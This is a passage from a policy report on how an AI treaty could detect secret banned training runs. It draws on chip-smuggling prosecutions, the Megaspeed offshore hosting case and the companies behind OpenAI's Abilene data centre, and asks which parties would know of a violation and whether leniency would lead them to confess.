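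Prosecutors have not named Company-1 or its customers. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the buyer was OBON, a Bangkok company behind Thailand's national AI effort, and that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of several end customers (*US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand*, 2026). American authorities have not publicly accused either company (Quartz, 2026). Alibaba denies any business relationship with Super Micro or OBON and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres (*US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, The Star, 2026). Nvidia told Reuters that it expects its partners to comply strictly with the rules.

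Liaw and Chang worked for the same company and allegedly acted together, so they count as one party. Sun, at least one other broker and Company-1 each count as another, because they had separate businesses and allegedly knew where the servers were going. That makes at least four parties, or at least three if Sun, who also worked for Super Micro as a contractor, took orders from Liaw. The logistics firm would add another if it knew what it was repacking. Super Micro counts as a separate party only if managers outside the scheme knew about it. If its employees deceived it, as it maintains, it had nothing to confess until it found out.

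The scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment as reported by The Indian Express, and was still going when the Commerce Department checked 26 months later. If each of four parties had a 2 per cent chance a year of confessing, the figure used for illustration in the previous section, the chance of at least one confession in 26 months would be 16 per cent. Silence would be likely even with four parties, so a single case is weak evidence about whether that figure is right.

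The parties also had a good reason to keep quiet. The trade was still growing in the spring of 2025, so Company-1 and the brokers could expect more orders. If they had confessed, they would have lost that income as well as their partners' goodwill.

### What exposed the scheme

Prosecutors have not disclosed what started their investigation. The Star reports that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export rules, played a central role. The evidence includes encrypted messages among the conspirators and surveillance footage, recorded before the official inspection, of Sun and another broker in a warehouse that Company-1 rented.

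It is unclear how investigators obtained the film and the messages. They could have come from a search, a court order or a participant who decided to cooperate. No public evidence shows that anyone in the scheme confessed before the authorities suspected it. The inspection probably contributed to the case, since prosecutors filed the indictment only three months later, but officials may have inspected Company-1 because they already had doubts about it.

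Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts earlier but could not stop the shipments. If the allegations are true, a member of the company's own board was working against them. About one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025 came from Company-1, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). That gave Super Micro a reason not to investigate closely, though it doesn't show that other managers knew where the servers went.

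*Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) describes two inquiries in which the company cleared its own management. In 2024, after the accounting firm EY resigned mid-audit, a board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to get round the controls. If the indictment is right, the smuggling was under way at the time. After the indictment, the independent directors hired outside lawyers and forensic accountants for a new inquiry. In August 2026 they announced that they had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme or that the company had sold restricted products to banned buyers. The company released few details. It also dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its rules.

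This inquiry cannot substitute for a confession, because it began after the indictment and Super Micro chose what to publish. The company has also received subpoenas from a federal grand jury and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, so the official investigation continues.

Many people may have seen part of the scheme. Liaw and others discussed bringing in 100 people, including forklift operators, to prepare warehouses for auditors, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report on the indictment quoted in Law in Action's blog post *For the Love of Motherland*. Any of these workers could have become a whistleblower, but someone hired for a few days might not have known that moving the real servers to China was illegal.

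### Sun's guilty plea and Liaw's denial

Tom's Hardware reported that Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty at first. On 8 October 2026, almost seven months after his arrest, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The March indictment had charged him with three counts, none for obstruction.

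Sun pleaded guilty under an agreement with prosecutors, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, from Tom's Hardware, notes that the details of any cooperation remain undisclosed, so it is unknown whether he has agreed to give evidence against the others. The court expects to sentence him on 8 September 2027, several months after Liaw's trial is due to start. American courts often postpone sentencing a cooperating defendant until he has testified, so the date would fit a cooperation deal, but it doesn't prove there is one.

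Liaw still denies the charges. The judge first set his trial for 2 November 2026, a date that some reports of Sun's plea repeated, but has since moved it to March 2027, the date Gerut also gives. Rubenfeld (2026) explains the delay in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. Liaw's lawyer had told the court in June that Super Micro's response to the grand jury subpoena might include documents that would help the defence.

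Sun's plea establishes his own guilt, but not that Liaw or Chang took part. Chang has not appeared in court, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

If Sun testifies, the case will show how useful a broker's evidence can be. A broker in his position would have dealt with people at the manufacturer, the buyer and probably the other brokers, so he could have explained how they were connected. He would have been better placed to do this than the typical supplier imagined in the previous section, which might know only the developer.

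### Taiwan and Singapore

Taiwanese prosecutors are pursuing their own case. In June 2026, investigators searched Super Micro's premises and the homes of six people, according to Tom's Hardware. The company disputes that it was raided and says it gave investigators access voluntarily. In August, prosecutors indicted nine people, including employees of Nvidia and Super Micro. The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?* summarises the case, which concerns 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips that a customer had ordered for a facility in Taiwan. More than half of the servers allegedly went to Chinese customers instead, some directly and others through Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong.

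Servers of this type usually hold eight chips, so more than 500 chips would have reached China. Even if they were only as fast as the older H100, these chips could complete the smallest training run banned by the MIRI draft in about three weeks, although this case involved perhaps a fiftieth as many servers as the American one.

Zafar (2026) explains in *Super Micro Insists Cooperation as Taiwan Authorities Storm Offices* that re-exporting the chips to China isn't a crime under Taiwanese law. The two Super Micro employees face charges of breach of trust and forgery instead. A participant in Taiwan could confess to forging documents, but Taiwan could not offer leniency for an export offence that its law does not recognise, and its prosecutors could not promise that American prosecutors would not prosecute. For leniency to work across borders, a treaty would have to require each state to criminalise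 the same violations and respect immunity granted by an agreed authority.

Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister, said the tip did not come from any country (The Star, *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia may have been bound*, 2025). In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Super Micro about who would use their servers. In July 2026, they filed further charges against four people and four companies (Hsiao, *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*, 2026).

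Among these cases, the tip is the clearest example of a disclosure that came before a police investigation. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether the informant was an employee, a competitor or a member of the scheme. The tip is weak evidence for leniency because it was anonymous, and an authority can grant immunity only to someone it can identify. But it shows that a person with no legal power to inspect can start an inquiry.

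Cooperation between governments has been poor, at least by Singapore's account. In April 2026, Shanmugam told parliament that the United States had not approached Singapore with information about Singaporean involvement in the New York case (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*, 2026). On 12 November, the ministry said it had also been investigating Super Micro, whose cooperation it called limited. It complained that the Justice Department and the FBI had given it little help despite repeated requests since September 2025. Super Micro says it has answered all of Singapore's requests. The Singaporean investigation covers several companies, including the cloud company Megaspeed, and is separate from the American prosecution.

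A company deciding whether to confess would need to know which of these governments it had to satisfy. The United States might still prosecute a company that confessed in Singapore, and Singapore might not learn of the evidence for months if the company confessed in the United States. Both possibilities make immunity from a single country less valuable.

### Operation Gatekeeper and the meaning of a guilty plea

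Federal prosecutors in Houston announced a smaller case, Operation Gatekeeper, in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and export offences. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors also charged two businessmen from New York and Virginia. As in the Super Micro case, the scheme depended on several people with separate businesses, and the known guilty pleas came after investigators had identified the participants. Hsu pleaded guilty before the case was announced, so he may have helped investigators with the rest of it, but the plea alone doesn't show that he did.

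Such pleas do not show that smugglers would inform on each other if a government offered them leniency, because a smuggler who pleads guilty after arrest faces very different risks from one who confesses before being detected.

The company in the previous section turned down full immunity because it valued silence at $3.4 million. If the police arrested its managers a few weeks later, the income would stop and the chance of conviction would rise to, say, 90 per cent. With a fine of $10 million, fighting the charges would cost an expected $9 million, while a guilty plea that halved the fine would cost $5 million. The company would therefore plead guilty, on much worse terms than the immunity it had turned down.

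Sun was in a worse position after his arrest than this company, because prosecutors had film of him. Also, about nine in ten defendants in American federal courts plead guilty, including many who acted alone. Neither his plea nor Hsu's is much evidence of what they would have done before anyone suspected them.

The months just before the arrests are more informative, because in Motta and Polo's model an open review prompts confessions. Super Micro's audit of August 2025 should have made the participants nervous, and the Commerce Department's inspection even more nervous. As far as the public record shows, nobody came forward. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators prepared for the inspection together and that Sun made false statements to the inspecting officer.

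This is some reason not to expect confessions as soon as inspectors arrive, but it is not a fair test of leniency. Without antitrust's first-to-file rule, a broker who confessed could not be sure of immunity or know that his partners had lost their chance of it. A treaty could offer clearer terms. But the participants may also have expected to pass the inspection, in which case even a promise of immunity might not have persuaded them to confess.

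### How much smuggling goes undetected

Court cases reveal only the smuggling that authorities caught. The most widely cited estimate of the total comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is indirect.

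Comparing the court cases with estimated smuggling shows roughly how much has escaped detection. If smuggling continued in 2025 at the median rate for 2024, it totalled 280,000 chips over the two years. Besides Super Micro and Gatekeeper, the main American case is from October 2026, when, Constantin reports, prosecutors charged a Californian man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. If all of Company-1's purchases went to China, the three cases come to almost $3 billion, or about 95,000 chips at the MIRI draft's price, which is about a third of the total. If only the $510 million that prosecutors specified went there, the three cases come to about 31,000 chips, or 11 per cent.

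On these assumptions, between two-thirds and nine-tenths of smuggled chips have gone undetected. The calculation assumes that the allegations are true, that all three schemes fall mostly within the two years, and that one price fits several kinds of chip. Cases outside the United States would change the estimate a little. Malaysia has charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Those servers would add about 7,000 chips if each held eight and none overlapped with the other cases. The low end of Grunewald and Fist's range, 10,000 chips a year, looks doubtful because the American cases alone would account for more.

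Detection also came late. Prosecutors revealed the Super Micro case about ten months after the busiest weeks of smuggling they describe, which gave the buyers time to train many models.

The Super Micro case also makes detection look more likely than it is for most smugglers. The Gatekeeper and Californian cases together involved about 15,000 chips, or 6 to 7 per cent of the assumed total excluding Company-1's chips. Over two years, that suggests everyone else faced a risk of discovery of roughly 3 per cent a year. In the previous section's example, a company did better to stay silent until the risk reached 10 per cent. If that example is roughly right, a typical smuggler still making sales would have little reason to accept immunity alone, unless a partner seemed likely to confess first or the authorities offered a reward.

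## Hosting abroad: Megaspeed and Chinese use of data centres in Southeast Asia

A Chinese company that can't import AI chips can still use them if somebody installs them in another country. It sends its data and programs over the network to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, trains its model on the chips there, and downloads the result. A host that only rents out its chips can let inspectors count them, because they are all still there. The smugglers in the Super Micro case, by contrast, allegedly had to fill a warehouse with props before inspectors arrived.

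Until November 2026 this kind of renting appeared to be legal. It is still relevant to an AI treaty because it shows who takes part when a developer and its chips are under different governments. It is weaker evidence about secrecy, since people who think they are obeying the law have no violation to report.

### When renting abroad was legal

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So when the United States restricted sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022, Chinese companies could still rent them abroad. A year later, BIS barred exporters from sending such chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The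 National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary, notes that the rule did not specify whether this covered renting. Meanwhile, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres that already exceed it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule also covers a host that imported nothing itself but starts serving such customers with chips it already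 has.

The National Law Review calculates that the limit equals about 758 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, 758 H100s would finish the smallest training run the MIRI draft bans in about 15 days, so a treaty that strict would need a much lower limit. The rule also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there were never exported.

BIS now claims that some of the earlier renting was illegal too. It says the 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past arrangements "contestable".

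It is also unclear whether BIS had the power to make all of the new rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control remote use. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. The bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

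### What Megaspeed bought and who used it

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is the best-known case. It registered in 2015 as 7Road International, which is also the name of a Chinese gaming company, and became Megaspeed in March 2023. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports from company filings that Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million. Megaspeed and the Singapore company that owns it, Swiftdata, list the same two people as their only officers.

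*The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Most came through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of the investigation. Bloomberg later estimated that Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. At the MIRI draft's prices, $2 billion would buy about 64,000 H100-equivalents, and $4.6 billion would buy about 147,000.

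Megaspeed has used data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and, by some accounts, Thailand. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents data-centre space, according to a ministry statement quoted in the Romanian news report *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* (Știrile ProTV).

American officials suspect that Megaspeed helped Chinese companies get round the export controls. It could have rented them chips in Southeast Asia, which may have been legal at the time, or sent chips on to China, which would have been smuggling. The evidence for smuggling is circumstantial. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported far more chips than its known data centres seemed to use. According to a retelling by Crypto News Navigator, reporters also found a company with the same branding advertising jobs working on restricted Nvidia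 chips near a site in Shanghai. These findings justify an investigation, but they don't show that the missing chips are in China.

Megaspeed's ownership also matters because, if its ultimate parent company is Chinese, exporters needed a licence to sell it restricted chips regardless of who used them. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle*, describes Megaspeed as an offshore unit that 7Road created, whereas World Trade Scanner says that it split from 7Road.

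### What the authorities have found

The American investigation began in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, according to an official statement summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). American and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed together in June 2025. The Justice Department now leads the criminal investigation.

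On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) explains that American exports to them now need a licence, which the department will probably refuse. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the order does not say any diversion took place. Earlier that month, International Business Times' *Megaspeed International* reported that nobody had publicly charged the company.

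Singapore is investigating only whether Megaspeed broke Singapore's own laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that investigators had questioned a former chief executive and released her because they had no basis for prosecution, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Malaysian customs officers are checking whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips, which it has never had a permit to do.

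Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal inquiry, according to the Turkish report *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor* in Ekonomist. Thairath Online reports that Nvidia has repeatedly said it found no evidence of diversion. Nvidia has since set up a committee to oversee export controls.

No public account explains why the American investigation began, so a tip from someone inside the business could have prompted it. Most of the public information comes from journalists and company filings.

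### Who would know under a treaty

Suppose a developer used a host abroad, like Megaspeed, to train a model that an AI treaty banned. The developer would be the principal, and its helpers would be the hosting company, the landlord, the local utility, the chip seller and perhaps the host state.

The hosting company would be the most useful witness. It would know who was paying, how many chips the customer used and for how long, though perhaps not what the customer was training. But if the host were really the developer's foreign branch, it would not count as a separate party, so inspectors would need to know who owned it before they could expect an offer of leniency to persuade it to report a violation.

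The landlord and the utility could lead inspectors to the site, but neither would normally know who was using the chips from abroad.

Chip sellers have usually known little about their customers' customers. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and other intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware, so it may never deal with the host. The new American rule requires sellers to find out what checks a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including checks on who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information and the seller ships the chips anyway, the law presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use. Nvidia has also told buyers that it won't supply companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese customers, Mint reports.

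These measures could make the chip seller a knowing party, which leniency could then persuade to confess. But the seller would still get most of its information from the host. If the host lied convincingly, the seller would have nothing to confess, and the host would be the only knowing party besides the developer.

### The host state as inspector or accomplice

Malaysia has gradually increased its oversight of AI chips and data centres. In June 2025 its trade ministry said that AI servers were not controlled goods and that data centres "are free to make their own commercial decisions", though it offered to help other governments monitor sensitive trade (Fortune, 2025). In July it began requiring permits to export advanced American AI chips from Malaysia. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard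 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

With these records, Malaysia could notice missing chips or a data centre that used too little power for the chips its operator claimed to have. Malaysia would still not know what a foreign customer was training. To find that out, a treaty would have to give the host state or international inspectors access to the hosting company's records.

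A host state also has reasons to ignore violations. Data centres bring investment and rent, and a strict government may lose them to a neighbour. If the state helps to conceal a violation, fewer of the parties involved are independent, because the state can punish companies on its territory for talking.

| Position of the host state | Separate participants | Who might confess |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty member that inspects honestly | Five: developer, host, landlord, utility, chip seller | The host, and any other supplier that knows |
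| Outside the treaty and indifferent | The same five | The chip seller, if it knows and a treaty member has power over it; the host has broken no local law |
| Accomplice that controls the local companies | Three: developer, host state with its companies, chip seller | The host state, or the chip seller if it knows |

The table's count excludes an honest host state because it takes no part in the violation. A complicit host state is counted, but the hosting company, landlord and utility are then counted as part of it. If the chip seller suspects nothing, only the developer and the host state could report each other.

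Governments sometimes change sides, since a new government may dislike its predecessor's arrangement or another country may offer something better. A treaty could encourage this by reducing the penalty for a host state that reported a violation on its own territory and handed over the evidence. The new American rule already gives host countries some reasons to cooperate. BIS threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that "tolerate evasion", and it will consider a host country's cooperation on enforcement when deciding on licences, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. A treaty would have to add a promise of lighter treatment for a state that had already helped a violator.

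A state that never joined the treaty doesn't have to make such a report. Treaty members could still stop selling it chips and spare parts, as the United States can with companies on the Entity List. That would hurt a host that wanted to expand, but it wouldn't switch off the chips already installed. Cutting off sales would also matter less if the developer's own country made the chips.

### Confessing to several governments

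BIS has asked companies that broke the 2023 rule, as it now interprets it, to report themselves. A company in Megaspeed's position would have good reason to hesitate, because it would have to satisfy the Justice Department as well as BIS and, like the companies in the Super Micro case, authorities in more than one country. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' "unilateral export controls", so it has no obvious reason to honour an American promise of leniency for breaking them.

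Host companies also can't be sure what they would be confessing to. A data centre that applies for a licence by February must disclose that it serves Chinese companies. If those companies used more than half of its computing power, applying may amount to admitting a violation that, by BIS's account, could date back to 2023, though the host's lawyers may reasonably argue that no violation occurred. A treaty would work better if it had a clear start date, announced in advance, and gave immunity for anything reported before then, as long as the host stopped the forbidden work.

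In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). This would suit a host that became suspicious of a customer, but a host that had knowingly helped with the misuse would also need immunity.

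Immunity granted by one authority might not protect the host from the customer's government, even if all the treaty's members respected it. If that government had ordered the violation, it could use other laws to punish the host without openly breaking its promise of immunity. It could bar the host from its market, seize the host's property or arrest any employees who visited. An owner with relatives in the customer's country might worry more about them than about any fine.

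A host that confessed could also lose a lot of business. Suppose it had Megaspeed's 2024 revenue of $294 million, earned half of that from customers in one country, and lost them all after confessing. Its revenue would fall by $147 million a year, or $441 million over three years. It would save some costs and might find new customers, but it would still owe money on chips bought for the old ones. The $20 million reward in the earlier example would make up for little of this loss. The treaty's members could offer to rent the idle machines for lawful work, which might cost them less than a much larger reward because they would get computing power for their money.

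These pressures also depend on how much of the host's business comes from the customer. A host with a hundred small customers could afford to report one of them, but a host built for a single foreign developer would probably go bankrupt if it reported that developer. Such a host would also be the most likely to have worked out what its customer was doing.

### Whether a border makes exposure more likely

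A developer that trains a banned model on its own machines at home doesn't need a hosting company. If it trains the model abroad, it has to trust a host it may not control, in a country where another government can send in the police. This should make exposure more likely.

But the developer can choose the country, and it will look for one where inspectors are weak and the host is loyal. Stricter checks in one country do little good if the developer can easily use another, as with the four routes that Baker and colleagues describe. Information also doesn't pass easily between countries. The American, Singaporean and Malaysian authorities each have power over a different part of Megaspeed's business. More than a year after the first investigation began, and six months after the joint inspection, Malaysia still said that it had no clear evidence of a violation.

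The earlier model shows how these effects compare. Suppose a developer working alone at home faces a 5 per cent chance each year that inspectors will discover it. In another country that chance might be only 2 per cent, but the host would know about the violation and have a 2 per cent chance each year of confessing. The secret would then survive the year with a probability of 0.98 × 0.98, or 96 per cent, compared with 95 per cent at home, so moving abroad would be slightly safer. If a second independent party also knew and was as likely to confess as the host, the probability would fall to 94 per cent, and staying at home would be safer.

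In this example, each additional knowing party matters about as much as two percentage points of inspection risk. Hosting abroad would therefore be quite useful to inspectors if the host state checked data centres as strictly as the developer's own government did, because it would add knowing parties without lowering the inspection risk. If the developer's government is behind the violation, it won't inspect honestly at home, and an independent host abroad is probably the treaty's best chance of exposing it. That government would therefore have good reason to keep the work at home if it had enough chips there.

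Hosting abroad helps a violator most when the host state is lax and the host company is afraid of its customer. The chance that the host confesses might then be close to zero, and the risk from inspectors would also be lower than at home. Megaspeed's record can't show how common this combination is, because much of what its customers allegedly did may have been legal. The licence applications due by February 2027 will be better evidence, since they will show how many hosts are willing to name their Chinese customers when they could lose their supply of chips by staying silent.

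## Rented clusters: the companies behind OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas

Developers also rent chips in their own country. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains and runs models at a site in Abilene, Texas, that other companies built and equipped. The site is lawful, and nobody accuses any of them of hiding anything there. It is also well documented, so we can count the organisations behind one frontier cluster and ask which of them would notice if the developer using it broke an AI treaty.

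### At least ten organisations

*OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a data-centre profile by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that by November 2026 the site had the computing power of 1.02 million H100s and had cost $31.2 billion. OpenAI uses the site's chips, but Oracle, an American software and cloud company, owns them.

The data-centre developer Crusoe built the eight buildings. Crusoe (2025) describes a $15 billion joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, to fund them. *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), an announcement by Blue Owl's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis, reports that the venture also took a $2.3 billion construction loan, arranged by JPMorgan Chase, for the first two buildings. The announcement identifies the company leasing the whole project only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant". Data Center Dynamics notes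 earlier reports that this was Oracle. The venture therefore seems to lease the site to Oracle, with OpenAI as Oracle's customer.

Most of the contracts are confidential, so the last column of this table is an inference from each organisation's role.

| Organisation | Role at Abilene | What it would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Uses the chips | Everything |
| Oracle | Owns the chips and rents them out | Which chips are busy, how hard and for how long |
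| Crusoe | Built the site and operates it | Heat, power use and breakdowns in each building |
| Blue Owl, Primary Digital | Co-funded the buildings | The lease and the rent |
| JPMorgan Chase | Arranged the first construction loan | The tenant's name and its ability to pay |
| Lancium | Owns the land and electrical infrastructure, according to the directory Data Center Observer | How much power the site draws |
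| Nvidia | Supplies the chips | How many went to the site |
| SoftBank | Invests in Stargate, the wider building programme | Costs and progress |
| Grid power supplier | Sells electricity to the site, which also has a gas plant | Total demand from the grid |

That makes ten organisations, not counting the unnamed firms that assembled the servers. Nobody could keep the existence of such a site secret. Thousands of builders have also worked at Abilene, and Epoch AI could date the opening of each building from permits, company statements and satellite pictures of cooling equipment and parked cars.

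The lenders, the landowner and the power supplier would see nothing unusual if a developer secretly did a small banned training run at the site. The smallest run the MIRI draft bans takes 10²⁴ operations, which the whole site could perform in about 16 minutes at the speed assumed earlier. More realistically, a developer could set aside 1,000 H100-equivalents, a thousandth of the site, for twelve days. Their power draw would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation of an 824-megawatt load.

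Crusoe is closer to the machines, but probably not close enough to expose a violation. Winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling early in 2026 and took several buildings offline for days. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*, Bloomberg reported that reliability problems had strained relations between Crusoe and Oracle, though both companies say they work well together. A quarrel like that might make a partner willing to talk to inspectors, but Crusoe would know about the cooling and power, and very little about what the chips were computing.

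So although ten organisations make the site possible, probably no more than two, OpenAI and Oracle, would know about a banned run on it.

### What Oracle could see without reading OpenAI's data

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what cloud companies can record about a customer's work. It draws on research by Lennart Heim and colleagues, who proposed using cloud companies as checkpoints for AI regulation.

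A customer has to tell the cloud company in advance how many machines it wants, of what type and for how long. Cloud companies also keep billing details, internet addresses and times of access. To look after their equipment, they record energy use and the data traffic between machines and into and out of the cluster. Some also record how busy each chip and its memory are. Cloud companies don't collect a customer's code, training data or model settings, because that would violate the customer's privacy.

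The booking alone caps the size of a job. If a customer has N chips for t seconds, and each can do at most s operations a second, the job can't exceed N × t × s operations. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so 100 of them can do at most 5 × 10²³ in 30 days. A host could therefore use the invoice to rule out a breach of the draft's main limit of 10²⁴, but not of its 10²³ limit on further training of existing models. For 1,000 chips over twelve days, the maximum is 2 × 10²⁴. That job would just reach the main limit at half speed, so the host would need to know how busy the chips were.

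The host also has to work out what kind of job the customer is running, a task researchers call workload classification. In the usual method of training, each chip processes its own share of the data, and the chips combine their results before the next step. This produces heavy, regular traffic inside the cluster. A cluster that answers users' questions exchanges more data with the outside, and its load rises and falls with demand. Seferis and Fist think cloud companies could use such differences to tell training from other work, even if the customer tried to disguise it.

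Some of their assumptions fit a strict treaty badly. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies could host frontier training, but far more than ten could host 1,000 chips. They also assume that the cloud companies report large jobs to one another or to a central body, since a customer might split the work among several hosts that each see only part of it. They count their method as a success if a secret developer needs three years or more instead of about 18 months. Delay matters less against a twelve-day run, because the developer has plenty of time to try again.

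Abilene raises a further difficulty. OpenAI rents whole buildings there for years, so Oracle can't treat each job as a new booking, and how closely Oracle monitors what OpenAI runs isn't public. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* reports that the site is used both for training and for serving users. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, runs training, research and customer requests on one common pool of chips and hasn't published how it divides that pool. Less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. A long training job on a rented cluster is therefore normal for now, but it would stand out more under a treaty that allowed existing services and stopped most training.

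Even a host that recognises a training run can't tell whether the run breaks a rule about the model itself. The MIRI draft allows some mid-sized runs if they use approved techniques, but those techniques are in the customer's code. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before deploying it widely. The host's power and network records contain nothing about such tests. Security features in the chips might one day let a customer prove what it ran without revealing its code. Heim and colleagues thought chip makers would need two to four years to build this in. Until then, a host can give good evidence about little besides the size of a run.

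### A host that is deceived, looks away or conspires

Suppose a treaty lets developers keep serving existing models, and a developer secretly uses part of a rented cluster to train a new one.

The host may believe what the developer tells it about how the cluster is used. It would then have nothing to self-report, but inspectors who already suspect the developer could still use the host's records.

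Another host's engineers might notice that part of the cluster looks like training, and its managers might decide not to ask. This host is a knowing party, and it holds the logs and perhaps some embarrassing emails. But if the treaty doesn't require it to ask questions or report what it sees, it may not have broken any rule, and a company that faces no penalty gains nothing from immunity.

A conspiring host has agreed to help, for instance by giving inspectors false records. Leniency suits this kind of host best because it has the best evidence and the most to fear. A developer would prefer a host it can deceive, or one that isn't curious, because that leaves one fewer conspirator who might report the violation.

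A rule requiring hosts to identify their customers and report jobs above a set size would make it harder for a host to stay ignorant of how its chips were used. The host would also have to check the customer's description of the job against its own records. A host that didn't check would be breaking the rules itself, so it would have something to confess, and its employees would have something specific to report if it didn't.

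Requiring the host to identify its customers helps when a shell company rents the chips. At Abilene everyone knows who the customer is, so only the reporting requirement would help. If the host had to report bookings before work began, inspectors might stop a run before the model existed, whereas a confession would often come too late. For a customer that has rented whole buildings for years, the host would have to report changes in how the customer used the chips.

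Some hosts would do all this and still be deceived. How many depends largely on whether they may take the customer's word. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), a submission from a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that hosts should be able to rely on customers' own certifications about AI models when deciding what to report. This is understandable, because hosts don't see the code. But a host with a signed certificate on file would again have nothing to confess. A reasonable compromise would be to accept the certificate only while the host's own records were consistent with it. If a customer certified that 1,000 chips were answering users' questions but almost no data left the cluster, the host would have to ask why.

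### The American proposal of January 2024

The i2Coalition was responding to a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed on 29 January 2024. The rule would have required American companies that rent out computing, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training, as Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains. The reports would have covered large models that someone could use for malicious cyber activity. The department could also have restricted or banned business with particular customers or countries.

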